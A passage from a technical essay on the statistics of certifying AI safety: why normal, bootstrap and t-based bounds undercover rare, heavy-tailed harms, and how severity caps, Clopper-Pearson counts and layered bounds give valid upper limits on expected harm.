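| Lognormal | 500 | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| Pareto | 50 | 86.4% | 91.4% |
| Pareto | 500 | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Mixture | 50 | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Mixture | 500 | 90.4% | 92.3% |

The mixture most resembles a set of harm scores, with many values near zero and a few large ones. At n = 50, the bootstrap helps least on the mixture, probably because a sample that small contains only two or three values from the lognormal part. Müller proves that for tails like this Pareto distribution's, with a finite variance but no finite third moment, the bootstrap t has no systematic advantage over the ordinary t-test as samples grow.

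Rarer events and heavier tails make coverage much worse. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) used the bootstrap to build intervals for a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that depended on heavy-tailed inputs. With fewer than 10 million samples, the intervals contained the true probability far less often than their nominal level. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) estimated the ratio of two means from data with infinite variance, and nominal 90% bootstrap intervals contained the true ratio less than 20% of the time.

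### Small benchmarks with 0/1 scores

AI evaluations have a related problem when the loss is only 0 or 1 but the benchmark is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that many recent benchmarks have a few hundred questions or fewer, because expert questions are expensive to write. FrontierMath has about 300 problems, SWE-bench Verified has 500, and MLE-bench has 75. CUAD, a set of 510 labeled contracts, cost an estimated $2 million. Larger benchmarks often consist of small subtasks that need separate analysis.

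Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 data sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower for smaller data sets, and bootstrap intervals also fell well short of 95%.

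The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all accuracies, only a tenth of which were within five points of 0 or 1. Harm rates are usually close to 0, where the shortfall can be larger. If the true harm rate is 1%, about 37% of samples of 100 outputs contain no harmful output. The average and the standard deviation are then both 0, so the evaluator reports an upper bound of 0. The one-sided normal bound covers the true rate only in the other 63% of samples.

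For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The *Wilson interval* tests each candidate harm rate θ using the standard error that θ itself implies, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), and keeps the rates compatible with the data. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all harm rates as equally likely and updates on the results. After 100 outputs with no harm, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.6% with Wilson and 2.9% with the Bayesian method. Both methods came close to their nominal coverage in the simulations, but neither guarantees it for every harm rate. For example, with 100 outputs and a true rate just above 2.6%, the Wilson bound's coverage is about 93%. Exact binomial intervals, which the section on counting covers, do guarantee nominal coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider them needlessly wide.

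These methods work because a 0/1 loss has only one unknown, the harm rate, which also determines the standard deviation. When severity varies, the mean does not determine the standard deviation. A mean of 0.07 is compatible with a standard deviation of 0.26, if 7% of outputs have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, or with one of 7.07, as in the audit example.

A correct bound on the harm rate doesn't help much either. In the most common audit sample, the Wilson bound on the harm rate is 2.24%, and the true rate is just over 2%. To convert this bound to expected harm, the evaluator has to multiply it by a severity. Using the average severity of the harmful outputs in the sample, which is 1, gives 0.022 again, while using the severity cap of 1,000 gives 22.4.

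The Bayesian method extends to more than two outcomes, and Bowyer and colleagues use it that way for other metrics. Suppose the evaluator decides in advance that the only possible losses are 0, 1 and 1,000, and treats all combinations of their probabilities as equally likely. The same sample then gives an upper bound of about 0.32. This bound is above the true mean only because the evaluator included 1,000 as a possible loss before seeing any data.

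Bowyer and colleagues don't object to the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions, but they decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe. Thousands are plenty for 0/1 scores whose average isn't too close to 0 or 1. In the audit example, the approximation fails even with 10,000 conversations.

### The case for the normal bound

Safety researchers have deliberately used the normal bound. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to keep the toxicity of a model's outputs, as rated by humans, below a limit without retraining the model. An automatic scorer rates each candidate response, and the system may only use responses that score below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the researchers take a set of prompts with human-rated responses and record, for each possible cutoff, the worst human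 rating among the responses it would let through for each prompt. They then estimate a tail risk, such as the average over the worst 10% of prompts, and add 1.645 standard errors. The method picks the highest cutoff for which this upper bound, and the bound at every lower cutoff, stays within the limit. If the risk is the plain mean, the bound is the one at the start of this section.

Chen and colleagues describe their guarantee as finite-sample, but their theorem gives 95% confidence only in the limit as the number of prompts grows. It also assumes that the ratings are bounded and have a continuous distribution, so it doesn't cover the audit example, where ratings take only three values.

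They defend the normal bound by arguing that the alternatives are wasteful. They compare it with two bounds that hold at any sample size, based on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality and the Berk-Jones statistic. Both control every percentile of the ratings at once, although the evaluator needs only one summary, so they are looser than necessary. A looser bound forces a stricter cutoff, so the system has to generate more responses before one passes. The normal bound is simple to compute, and its coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, while the coverage of the other two stays higher.

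Chen and colleagues tested three methods on 10,000 prompts, using the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human raters. All three kept the average risk on held-out prompts within the limit, and the normal bound needed the fewest responses, which supports the claim that it is more efficient. But an average over 15 random splits can't show that the limit holds 95% of the time. The setting was also favorable to the normal bound, because Detoxify scores never exceed 1 and the worst tenth of the 6,000 prompts used to choose the cutoff still contains 600 ratings. By contrast, the sample in the audit example contains an average of only 0.5 extreme losses.

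Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) describe researchers across the sciences facing the same dilemma in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*. Researchers can use Student's t, whose assumptions are unrealistic; the bootstrap, which has no guarantee; or valid bounds that are too wide to be informative about the mean.

Environmental regulators have had to make this choice. *Estimation of the Exposure Point Concentration Term Using a Gamma Distribution* (Singh, Singh and Iaci, 2002) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles contaminated land. The agency presumes a site is polluted and declares it clean only if a 95% upper confidence limit on the mean concentration is below the cleanup standard. Pollution data are usually skewed, with a few hot spots, so they pose much the same problem as harm scores.

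For highly skewed data, EPA's ProUCL software used to recommend a cautious limit based on Chebyshev's inequality, which a later section explains. Version 5.2 dropped that limit and in many cases now recommends Student's t. EPA argued that a limit should be judged on accuracy as well as coverage. Florida DEP, the state regulator, objected. Its *USEPA ProUCL Version 5.2 Review* cites simulations with 10 skewed measurements in which the recommended 95% limit had 80% coverage, and concludes that it "is really an 80 UCL". Version 5.2 makes no recommendation when the data are too skewed or too few.

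## Why every valid bound needs an assumption about the tail

In the most common audit sample, the normal approximation, Student's t and the bootstrap all give a bound far below the true expected harm. A better formula won't fix this if it uses only the sample, even when the evaluator knows that the variance is finite. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) shows that for any rule that always returns a finite confidence interval for the mean, there are distributions with finite variance under which the interval's chance of containing the mean is arbitrarily close to zero.

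### Two systems that produce the same data

A safer system might have no extreme losses, only a loss of 1 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. Its expected harm would be 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the audit system. About 61% of samples from the audit system contain no extreme loss, and those are practically the same as samples from the safer system.

Any rule with 95% coverage on the audit system can give a bound below 0.07 in at most 5% of samples. Even if all of these failures fall among the 61% of samples with no extreme loss, the rule still gives a bound of 0.07 or more in the remaining 56% of all samples, which is about 92% of those with no extreme loss. The safer system produces only samples with no extreme loss, so the rule also gives it a bound of 0.07 or more at least about 92% of the time.

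The problem gets worse when the extreme loss is rarer and larger. Suppose a third system has the same routine losses plus a loss of one billion with probability one in a million. Its expected harm is about 1,000, and 99% of its samples of 10,000 conversations contain no extreme loss. A rule that is also valid for this system must give the safer system a bound of at least 1,000 about 95% of the time.

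The general proof takes this to the limit. Let P be any loss distribution with mean μ, let m be any number above μ, and let U be an upper bound with 95% coverage on every distribution with finite variance. With a small probability ε, replace the loss by

M = μ + (m − μ)/ε.

The new distribution has mean m. A sample of n losses from it contains no replaced loss with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nε, and is then an ordinary sample from P. Since U reaches m in at least 95% of samples from the new distribution, it reaches m in at least 95% − nε of samples from P. Because ε can be as small as we like, U reaches m with probability at least 95% under P for every m, so it must be infinite at least 95% of the time, however safe the system is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the two-sided version in the same way.

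Conversely, if a rule always returns a finite bound, there is some m that the bound reaches in only 1% of samples from P. The rule's coverage on the mixture with mean m is then about 1%.

If P has a largest possible loss, so does every mixture in the proof. The evaluator therefore has to know a number for the severity cap, not just that a cap exists. More data doesn't help, because ε can shrink as n grows. Chen (2023) points out in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that the theorem also covers sampling plans that decide after each observation whether to continue, so an evaluator can't avoid the problem by testing until the results look convincing.

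Because harm scores are never negative, an evaluator can put a lower bound on expected harm from the data alone, but not an upper bound. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) treats non-negativity as a restriction that makes some valid inference possible without a cap or even a finite variance. For example, by Markov's inequality, the sample average reaches 20 times the true mean at most 5% of the time. One twentieth of the sample average is therefore a valid 95% lower bound on expected harm, or about 0.001 in the most common audit sample.

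### A small error is not a known error

Some results in robust statistics seem to contradict all this. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, show that for every distribution with finite variance, the median-of-means estimate (the median of the averages of several blocks of data) is within

2√2 × e × σ × √((1 + log(1/δ))/n)

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 conversations and δ = 0.05, this is 0.154σ. The evaluator doesn't need to know σ to calculate the estimate.

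But the evaluator does need σ to calculate the radius. In the audit example σ is 7.07, so the error is at most 1.09 with 95% probability. The most common sample has a standard deviation of only 0.14. An evaluator who used that instead of σ would get a radius of 0.02 and an upper bound of about 0.04, which is still too low. The theorem guarantees with high probability that the error is within a certain multiple of σ, but the evaluator doesn't know σ.

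The evaluator also cannot first compute an upper bound on σ from the sample, because a rare loss that shifts the mean changes the variance even more. Chen states, as a corollary of Bahadur and Savage's theorem, that for any estimator of the mean, no number computed from the data is guaranteed, with any positive probability, to exceed the estimator's expected error.

Devroye and colleagues also construct an interval that doesn't require σ. They split the sample into blocks, average each block, and report the interval from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the block averages. The method instead assumes that a block average has at least a one-in-three chance of falling on each side of the true mean. Distributions that are symmetric around their mean always meet this condition. Other distributions with finite variance meet it once the blocks are large enough, but how large depends on the distribution.

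Harm scores can fail this condition badly. With δ = 0.05, the method uses 254 blocks of 39 or 40 conversations each. In the audit example, fewer than 5% of such blocks average 0.07 or more. The upper end of the interval is usually about 0.026, the average of a block with one routine loss. An extreme loss affects only one of the 254 blocks, so the interval misses the true mean even when the sample contains one. Its coverage is practically zero, compared with 39% for the normal approximation.

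### How much of the sample is informative

Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, measure how far a distribution is from the impossible case. Write ξ = (X − μ)/σ for a loss measured in standard deviations from the mean, so that the average of ξ² is 1. They define a number α between 0 and 1 as the largest γ for which

E[ξ² × 1(ξ² ≤ nγ/log(1/δ))] ≥ γ.

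The indicator 1(…) drops every loss whose ξ² is above the cutoff nγ/log(1/δ). The condition holds if the remaining losses still account for at least a share γ of the variance. When α is near 1, nearly all of the variance comes from losses that a sample of size n can be expected to contain, but as α approaches 0, most of it comes from losses that the sample could easily miss. Hammouda and colleagues call nα the *effective sample size*.

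In the audit example, n/log(1/δ) is about 3,338, so the cutoff can't exceed 3,338 for any γ up to 1. An extreme loss has a ξ² of about 20,000, which is above the cutoff, so it drops out. The routine losses and the zeros account for about 0.00044 of the variance, which is α. The 10,000 conversations therefore give an effective sample size of about 4.4 for estimating how uncertain the average is.

A larger sample raises this number very slowly at first, to only 26 with 59,000 conversations. Just before 60,000, the cutoff passes 20,000, the extreme losses start to count, and α jumps to 1. At that point a sample contains three extreme losses on average, and the chance that it contains none has fallen to 5%. The same calculation gives the rule of thumb that if one kind of loss dominates the variance, α is small until that loss has a probability of at least log(1/δ)/n, or about 3/n.

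Hammouda and colleagues prove that, if an evaluator knows a lower limit on α, a valid interval exists with a length of order

σ × √(log(1/δ)/(nα)),

and that no valid interval can do better by more than a constant factor. This is the sub-Gaussian radius with n replaced by nα. In the audit example it is 5.8 instead of 0.12. If α is below log(1/δ)/n, the best possible length is of order σ and doesn't shrink as more data comes in.

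Their interval is a median-of-means estimate plus or minus

5 × σ̂ × √(log(1/δ)/(nα)),

where σ̂ is a robust estimate of the standard deviation, also based on a median over blocks. It can miss most of the variance, and dividing by √α compensates for this. In the most common audit sample, σ̂ is about 0.14. If the evaluator supplies the correct α of 0.00044, the upper end is about 0.6, which is safely above 0.07. If the evaluator supplies 0.25, it is about 0.04, which is too low. The first result is encouraging but not guaranteed, because the constants in the proof require an effective sample size of about 3,600.

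### Why nobody can learn α from the data

Hammouda and colleagues use another pair of distributions to rule out estimating α from the sample and using the estimate in the formula. In both, values usually come from the same normal distribution, with mean A and standard deviation 1. With probability log(1/δ)/n, the easy distribution instead gives a 0, while the hard one gives a value so far below zero that its overall mean is exactly 0. Reversing the signs gives the version for harm, with a rare value far above the rest.

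In Bahadur and Savage's theorem, the rare value can be arbitrarily large, but here its size is limited because the hard distribution must still have an effective share of about α. Hammouda and colleagues therefore set A to √(log(1/δ)/(nα)), which meets this condition. The easy distribution has a mean close to A and a much larger effective share that doesn't depend on α.

With probability of about δ, a sample contains no rare value and so gives no indication of which distribution produced it. No test can therefore tell the two distributions apart with a total error much below δ. An interval that was valid for the hard distribution but much shorter than A on data from the easy one would provide such a test, so no such interval exists. An evaluator who wants protection against distributions with a share as low as α has to accept the longer interval even when the system is an easy one.

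The same kind of pair shows that no estimate of the variance can be guaranteed accurate to better than a factor of about α. Here too, the data can establish a lower limit on σ for any distribution with finite variance, but an upper limit on σ requires a lower limit on α.

Hammouda and colleagues also argue that small values of α occur in practice, for example in insurance portfolios with very rare catastrophic claims. They stress that such observations may look like outliers but belong to the population, so removing them changes the quantity the analyst is estimating. An evaluator who deletes one shocking conversation as a fluke likewise changes what the evaluation estimates.

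### The simulation

Hammouda and colleagues compared their interval with Student's t and the interval of Devroye and colleagues on mixtures like the hard distribution above, with α set to 1, 0.25 and 0.1. They tuned the constants once, at α = 1, and gave their own method a lower limit of 0.25 throughout.

At α = 1, the new interval and the Devroye interval both reached the nominal coverage with similar lengths. At α = 0.25, the Devroye interval became less reliable, and at α = 0.1 its coverage fell well below the nominal level. Student's t also lost coverage as α fell. The new interval kept its coverage in all three cases, but it was longer.

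The result at α = 0.1 is better than the theory guarantees, since the true share was below the supplied limit of 0.25. It probably comes from slack in the constants, and an evaluator shouldn't count on it. Even the hardest of these mixtures is far easier than the audit example, whose α is more than 200 times smaller.

### Assumptions that make a bound possible

An evaluator can choose among several assumptions, and each needs evidence from outside the sample.

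A severity cap is the easiest assumption to explain. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, want coverage to hold for every distribution and every sample size, so Bahadur and Savage's theorem forces them to consider only distributions with a known range. The simplest such bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds B√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average, which is about 12.2 in the audit example with B = 1,000. This is a poor bound on an expected harm of 0.07, but it is valid and finite. The next section shows how much any method can improve on it with only a cap.

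When losses are measured in money, a cap could come from how the system is built. If an AI agent can issue refunds but the payment software rejects any above $1,000, then $1,000 is a defensible cap on the loss from a single refund. It doesn't cap losses from other actions, such as revealing a customer's medical records. An insurance policy limit is weaker evidence, because it caps what the insurer pays rather than the damage.

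A ceiling on the variance or the second moment allows individual losses of any size if the large ones are rare enough. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) notes that knowing a ceiling on the variance is enough to give a finite interval at any sample size and any confidence level. Evidence for a ceiling could come from a much larger set of conversations with a similar system. An extreme loss with a probability of 1 in 20,000 would occur about 65 times in the 1.3 million conversations that OpenAI's researchers analyzed. If such records supported a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for losses of 1,000, those losses would contribute at most 100 to the second moment. The evaluator would still have to argue that larger losses, absent from the records, add little, and to assume that the new system resembles the old one.

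If the variance might be infinite, a ceiling on a lower moment still works. Suppose the evaluator can put a ceiling on the average of |X − μ|^(1+β), for some β between 0 and 1. Devroye and colleagues prove that the error of the best estimator then shrinks like n^(−β/(1+β)), where n is the sample size. At β = 1, the finite-variance case, halving the error takes four times as much data. At β = 0.5 it takes eight times as much. Loss records from a comparable activity, such as payment fraud, could support a choice of β, but the evaluator also needs a numerical ceiling on the moment itself. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) stresses that a method can replace the ceiling on the variance with a ceiling on some other moment, but can't do without one.

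*Can we have it all?* (2025) uses moment restrictions to construct intervals that are valid at every sample size and whose coverage converges to the nominal level as n grows, without assuming that losses have a maximum.

A lower limit on α restricts the shape of the distribution, not its scale, so the evaluator doesn't need a dollar figure. But such a limit is hard to justify for AI systems. With 10,000 conversations, the evaluator would have to argue that most of the variance doesn't come from events rarer than about 1 in 3,300. In OpenAI's data on GPT-5.4, about 1 in 27,000 responses was an unsafe response about self-harm. Anyone who considers those responses much worse than common misbehavior would have trouble defending a large α.

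The strongest of these assumptions is that the tail follows a particular formula, such as the generalized Pareto distribution, whose parameters are estimated from the sample. Evidence for the formula could come from the mechanism that produces the losses or from long records of similar losses. Zhou's experiments with toxicity scores show how easily a fitted tail can mislead.

### Whether this makes certification circular

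An obvious objection to all of these assumptions is that they seem to leave the data with nothing to add. The test was meant to find out whether the system is dangerous, but the evaluator first has to assume a limit on how dangerous it can be.

Assuming something about the tail is usually different from assuming the conclusion, because the assumption implies a much weaker bound by itself than it does with test data. A cap of 1,000 alone implies only that expected harm is at most 1,000, and the most common audit sample reduces this bound to about 12. A ceiling of 50 on the second moment implies that expected harm is at most √50, or about 7.1, and with the same data Chebyshev's inequality reduces this to about 0.33.

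Hoeffding (1956), in *The Role of Assumptions in Statistical Decisions*, explains that a broader assumption is safer, but a narrower one can give better decisions if it is true. If a statistician keeps relaxing the assumptions, the best available rule may eventually do no better in the worst case than one that ignores the observations. Bahadur and Savage's theorem describes this extreme for the mean. An evaluator can check how close a certificate comes to this extreme by calculating the bound with and without the data. If the two numbers are nearly the same, the objection is right that the certificate only restates the assumption.

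Other people can also examine the assumption separately from the conclusion. An engineer can check whether the payment software really rejects refunds above $1,000. A single loss of 1,500 in the sample would disprove a cap of 1,000. But the sample can't confirm the cap, since 10,000 conversations without a violation are weak evidence about events with a probability of one in a million.

Part of the objection remains, because the 95% doesn't include the chance that the assumption is false. If an evaluator seriously doubts the cap, a 95% bound based on it doesn't justify 95% confidence in the system. The evaluator can at least report the result for several caps. Hoeffding's radius is proportional to the cap B, so for a reader who thinks a conversation could cause a loss of 10,000, the radius in the audit example is 122 instead of 12.2.

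## Counting extreme events under a severity cap

The simplest way to use a severity cap is to count the severe losses in the sample. The evaluator uses the count to compute an upper bound on the probability of a severe loss, then assumes that every severe loss is as bad as the cap allows. The resulting bound on expected harm is valid at any sample size, but it is often far above the true value.

### The exact bound on a harm rate

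Suppose k of n independent outputs are harmful. The *Clopper-Pearson* upper bound, which dates from 1934, is the harm rate U at which a count of k or lower would have a probability of exactly δ:

P(Binomial(n, U) ≤ k) = δ.

A count this low would be even less likely at any higher harm rate, so the evaluator rules those rates out. The bound falls below the true rate only if the count is in the lower tail of its distribution, which has total probability less than δ.

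Statisticians call this bound exact because it uses binomial probabilities instead of an approximation. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) notes that exact bounds guarantee at least the stated coverage but can exceed it, and that they aren't the shortest possible. For example, 100 outputs with no harm give a bound of 2.95%, and any harmful outputs would raise it. With 100 outputs, the bound therefore always covers a true rate below 2.95%.

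When no output is harmful, the equation reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For large n this is close to log(1/δ)/n, and log(1/0.05) is 2.996, so the 95% bound is about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%. Drug companies apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make such a side effect look more common than it is. This happens when people read the upper bound as an estimate.

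The evaluator must fix the number of prompts, n, before seeing any results. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the formula to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text, makes this a condition of the guarantee. Suppose the limit on the harm rate is 0.1% and a model's true rate is just above it. An evaluator tests 2,995 prompts and passes the model if no output is harmful. If exactly one output is harmful, the evaluator tests 1,747 more prompts and passes the model if none of the new outputs is harmful, because one harmful output in 4,742 also gives an upper bound of 0.1%. A single test with n fixed at either 2,995 or 4,742 would wrongly pass the model 5% of the time, but this two-step procedure passes it about 7.6% of the time.

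### The lowest bound a cap allows

If losses are capped at B, multiplying the upper bound on the harm rate by B gives an upper bound on the expected loss. When all n observed losses are zero, this bound is B(1 − δ^(1/n)), and no valid method gives a smaller one.

To see why, suppose a method reports some lower number u after n zeros. Then there is a probability p above u/B but below 1 − δ^(1/n). A system that loses B with probability p and 0 otherwise has expected harm pB, which is more than u. It produces n zeros with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is more than δ, so the method's bound is too low for this system with probability more than δ. Learned-Miller and Thomas give an example with losses between 0 and 1. A system with a 50% harm rate produces four zeros in a row 6.25% of the time, so after four zeros a valid 95% bound can't be below 0.5. The formula B(1 − δ^(1/n)) gives 0.53.

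In the audit example, B is 1,000 and n is 10,000, so the floor is about 0.30, more than four times the true expected harm of 0.07. The most common sample contains about 200 losses of 1 as well as zeros, but the floor still applies to any method whose bound never decreases when a loss in the sample increases. Bounds that use the observed variance, the subject of the next section, can't be lower than this floor either.

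The floor also gives the smallest sample that could certify a limit L on expected harm:

n ≈ B × log(1/δ)/L.

For B = 1,000 and L = 0.1, this is about 30,000 conversations, all of them harmless. The audit system would have only about a 22% chance of completing that many without an extreme loss, even though its expected harm is below the limit.

### Splitting losses into bands

Multiplying the whole harm rate by the cap works badly when most harm is mild, because it treats every routine loss as a possible loss of 1,000. In the most common audit sample, it gives an upper bound of 22.5, about the same as with the Wilson bound.

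A *layered bound* avoids most of this waste. The evaluator divides the possible losses into bands, computes an exact upper bound on the frequency of losses in each band, multiplies it by the largest loss in the band, and adds up the results. Each frequency bound gets a share of δ. If the shares add up to 0.05, the probability that any frequency bound is too low is at most 5%. If none is too low, the total is at least the true expected harm.

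For the audit example, take one band for losses above 0 and up to 1, and another for losses above 1 and up to 1,000. Each gets an error probability of 0.025. The calculation for the most common sample is:

| Band | Count in sample | Upper bound on frequency | Largest loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 1 | 200 | 2.29% | 1 | 0.023 |
| Above 1, up to 1,000 | 0 | 0.0369% | 1,000 | 0.369 |

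The bound totals about 0.39, and nearly all of it comes from a band in which the evaluator has observed no losses. One extreme loss in the sample would raise the bound to about 0.58.

An uneven split of δ gives a tighter bound here. With 0.049 for the upper band and 0.001 for the lower one, the bound is about 0.33, close to the floor. The lower band contains so many losses that a much stricter confidence level barely changes its contribution.

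Using more bands can lower or raise the bound. Suppose the evaluator uses four, with upper limits of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and splits δ equally. On the same sample the bound rises to 0.51, because three empty bands now add to it and each band has a smaller share of δ. But if the sample also contained 20 losses of 50, an evaluator using two bands would have to count each of those losses as 1,000, giving a bound of about 3.1. With four bands, the bound would be about 0.8.

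The evaluator can reduce how much empty bands add to the bound by bounding how often losses exceed each threshold. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an evaluator can certify the probability of exceeding a severity threshold in the same way as a 0/1 harm rate. With the four bands above, a loss of 500 counts as 1 for exceeding 0, plus 9 for exceeding 1, 90 for exceeding 10 and 900 for exceeding 100. The total is still 1,000, but the four-band bound on the most common sample drops from 0.51 to 0.46.

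The evaluator has to choose the bands, and the shares of δ, before seeing the data. In the most common sample, no loss exceeds 1, so someone who looked first might make 1 the top of the highest band. The bound would then be 0.022, the same wrong answer that the normal approximation gives. A less obvious mistake is to lower a band's limit from 100 to 50 because the largest observed loss in it was 50. The frequency bound holds only for a band fixed in advance. A separate pilot sample can guide the choice, as long as the evaluator leaves it out of the final count.

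Severity scales with a few named levels provide ready-made bands. Yuan and colleagues rated unsafe answers on a scale with the levels negligible, low, moderate and high. But "high" covers everything from a serious harm to a catastrophe, and the scale gives no number for the worst case. A layered bound needs that number, and it matters more than any other choice.

### What exact counts establish about language models

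Kaur applied the zero-event formula to eight evaluation suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. If a model's true harm rate is 0.1%, the chance that it produces no harmful output is 73.1% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59.4% on AdvBench, which has 520. Kaur calls this the probability of *false certification*. None of the eight suites has the 2,995 prompts needed to bring this probability below 5%, or the 4,603 needed to bring it below 1%. If the true harm rate is 1%, seven of the eight suites are large enough to bring it below 5%.

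The table gives some of Kaur's false-certification probabilities.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These are errors only if someone treats a clean run as proof that the harm rate is below the rate in the table. An evaluator who reports the Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't make that mistake. For example, a clean run on AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57%, which is correct for a model with a harm rate of 0.1%.

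Kaur also proves a limit on what benchmarks can show about rare harms. Suppose a regulator is unsure whether a model's harm rate is p or half of p, and no benchmark can have more than 100,000 independent prompts. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even finding no harmful outputs on all 100,000 prompts can't double the odds in favor of the lower rate. Kaur concludes that for such harms the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The result assumes a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent prompts, so a judge that also flags borderline outputs could raise p above the limit. Importance sampling, covered in a later section, instead changes how the evaluator draws the outputs.

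How much the limit matters depends on severity. A harm with a probability of 1.4 in 100,000 and a loss of 1,000 adds 0.014 to expected harm, less than the routine losses contribute in the audit example. If the loss is a million, the same probability adds 14.

Benchmark prompts often come from a small number of templates, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts would. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 and the correlation within a family is 0.1, a benchmark provides about as much information as one with 29% as many independent prompts. This is an approximation, and Kaur advises against putting the reduced number into the Clopper-Pearson formula. It is better to use a model that represents the correlation directly.

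Evaluators also have to make clear what they are counting. Anthropic reported in its Claude 2 model card that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur computes a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Because users receive individual responses, the share of responses that are harmful matters most to them, and it can't be calculated from the published numbers.

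*Lumos* uses Clopper-Pearson intervals to certify models that answer questions about driving scenes. For each type of scene, it takes 200 independent samples and computes a two-sided 95% interval for the probability of a correct answer. When Qwen2-VL was asked whether a right turn was possible, the interval was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. The road was always clear, so every error was an unnecessary refusal to turn. When Llava was asked whether the car needed to stop, the interval in clear weather was 19% to 30%. An error on that question could mean stopping unnecessarily or driving into a barrier, but both count the same under 0/1 scoring.

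With 200 samples, *Lumos* can easily expose failures this common, but it couldn't certify a very low failure rate. Even if all 200 answers were correct, the one-sided upper bound on the error rate would be 1.5%. *Lumos* also requires that the tools in the test keep no memory between samples. For example, an AI judge needs a fresh session for each answer, or the scores might not be independent.

Nazeri and colleagues' results show how little a very small test can rule out. They asked models for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three listed chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and no harmful answers, the two-sided 95% interval for the rate of harmful answers had an upper limit of about 26% for Phi-4 and 4% to 5% for Llama 3.2 3B on a similar prompt. These limits correspond to about 12 answers from Phi-4 and 70 to 95 shorter ones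 from Llama.

Nazeri and colleagues also searched for harmful answers and added up their probabilities, which gives a lower limit on the harm rate with no sampling error. For Llama, the highest lower limit on any prompt was about 6 in 10 million. Llama's harm rate on that prompt could therefore be anywhere from less than one in a million to about one in 20. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million by counting would require about 3 million answers, none of them harmful.

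### Where the cap comes from

Accountants have some of the best-justified caps, because a company that records a customer's debt as $500 can overstate it by at most $500. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a report by the US National Research Council, describes a simple bound on the total overstatement, which multiplies the number of records by an upper bound on the error rate and by the largest recorded amount. Auditors needed such a bound because their samples often contained few errors or none. Even in 55 sets of customer accounts that researchers picked because they had many errors, the median error rate was only 2.4%.

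Auditors can improve on this bound by sampling individual dollars instead of records, so that a $5,000 debt is ten times as likely to enter the sample as a $500 one. The loss per dollar is then at most 1, whatever the size of the largest record. An evaluator could do the same with an AI agent that issues refunds. If 3,000 refunded dollars are chosen at random and none was paid out wrongly, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of all refunded dollars were paid out wrongly. This works only because the evaluator knows the amount of each refund.

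Auditors also use the *Stringer bound*, which accounts for the sizes of the observed errors. When the report appeared, simulations suggested that this bound was conservative, but nobody had proved that it always reached its stated coverage. The layered bound is cruder, but its coverage has been proved.

For most chatbot conversations, no record shows a limit on the possible damage. A cap that nobody could dispute may be too high to use. If the loss is the number of deaths and the cap is the world's population, about 8 billion, then 10,000 harmless conversations give a bound of 2.4 million expected deaths per conversation. The evaluator needs a lower cap to get a useful result, and also has a financial reason to choose one, because the required sample size is proportional to the cap, B. Lowering the cap from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces the required sample size by 90%. Whoever pays for the test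 therefore shouldn't set the cap.

### If the cap is ten times too low

Suppose the extreme loss in the audit example is really 10,000, but the evaluator still uses a cap of 1,000. The expected harm is then 0.52 instead of 0.07. In 61% of samples there is no extreme loss, and the two-band bound is about 0.39, which is below the expected harm. In the other 39%, the evaluator sees a loss of 10,000, realizes that the cap is wrong and issues no certificate. Every certificate the evaluator issues is therefore false. With a cap of 10,000, the bound would have been about 3.7.

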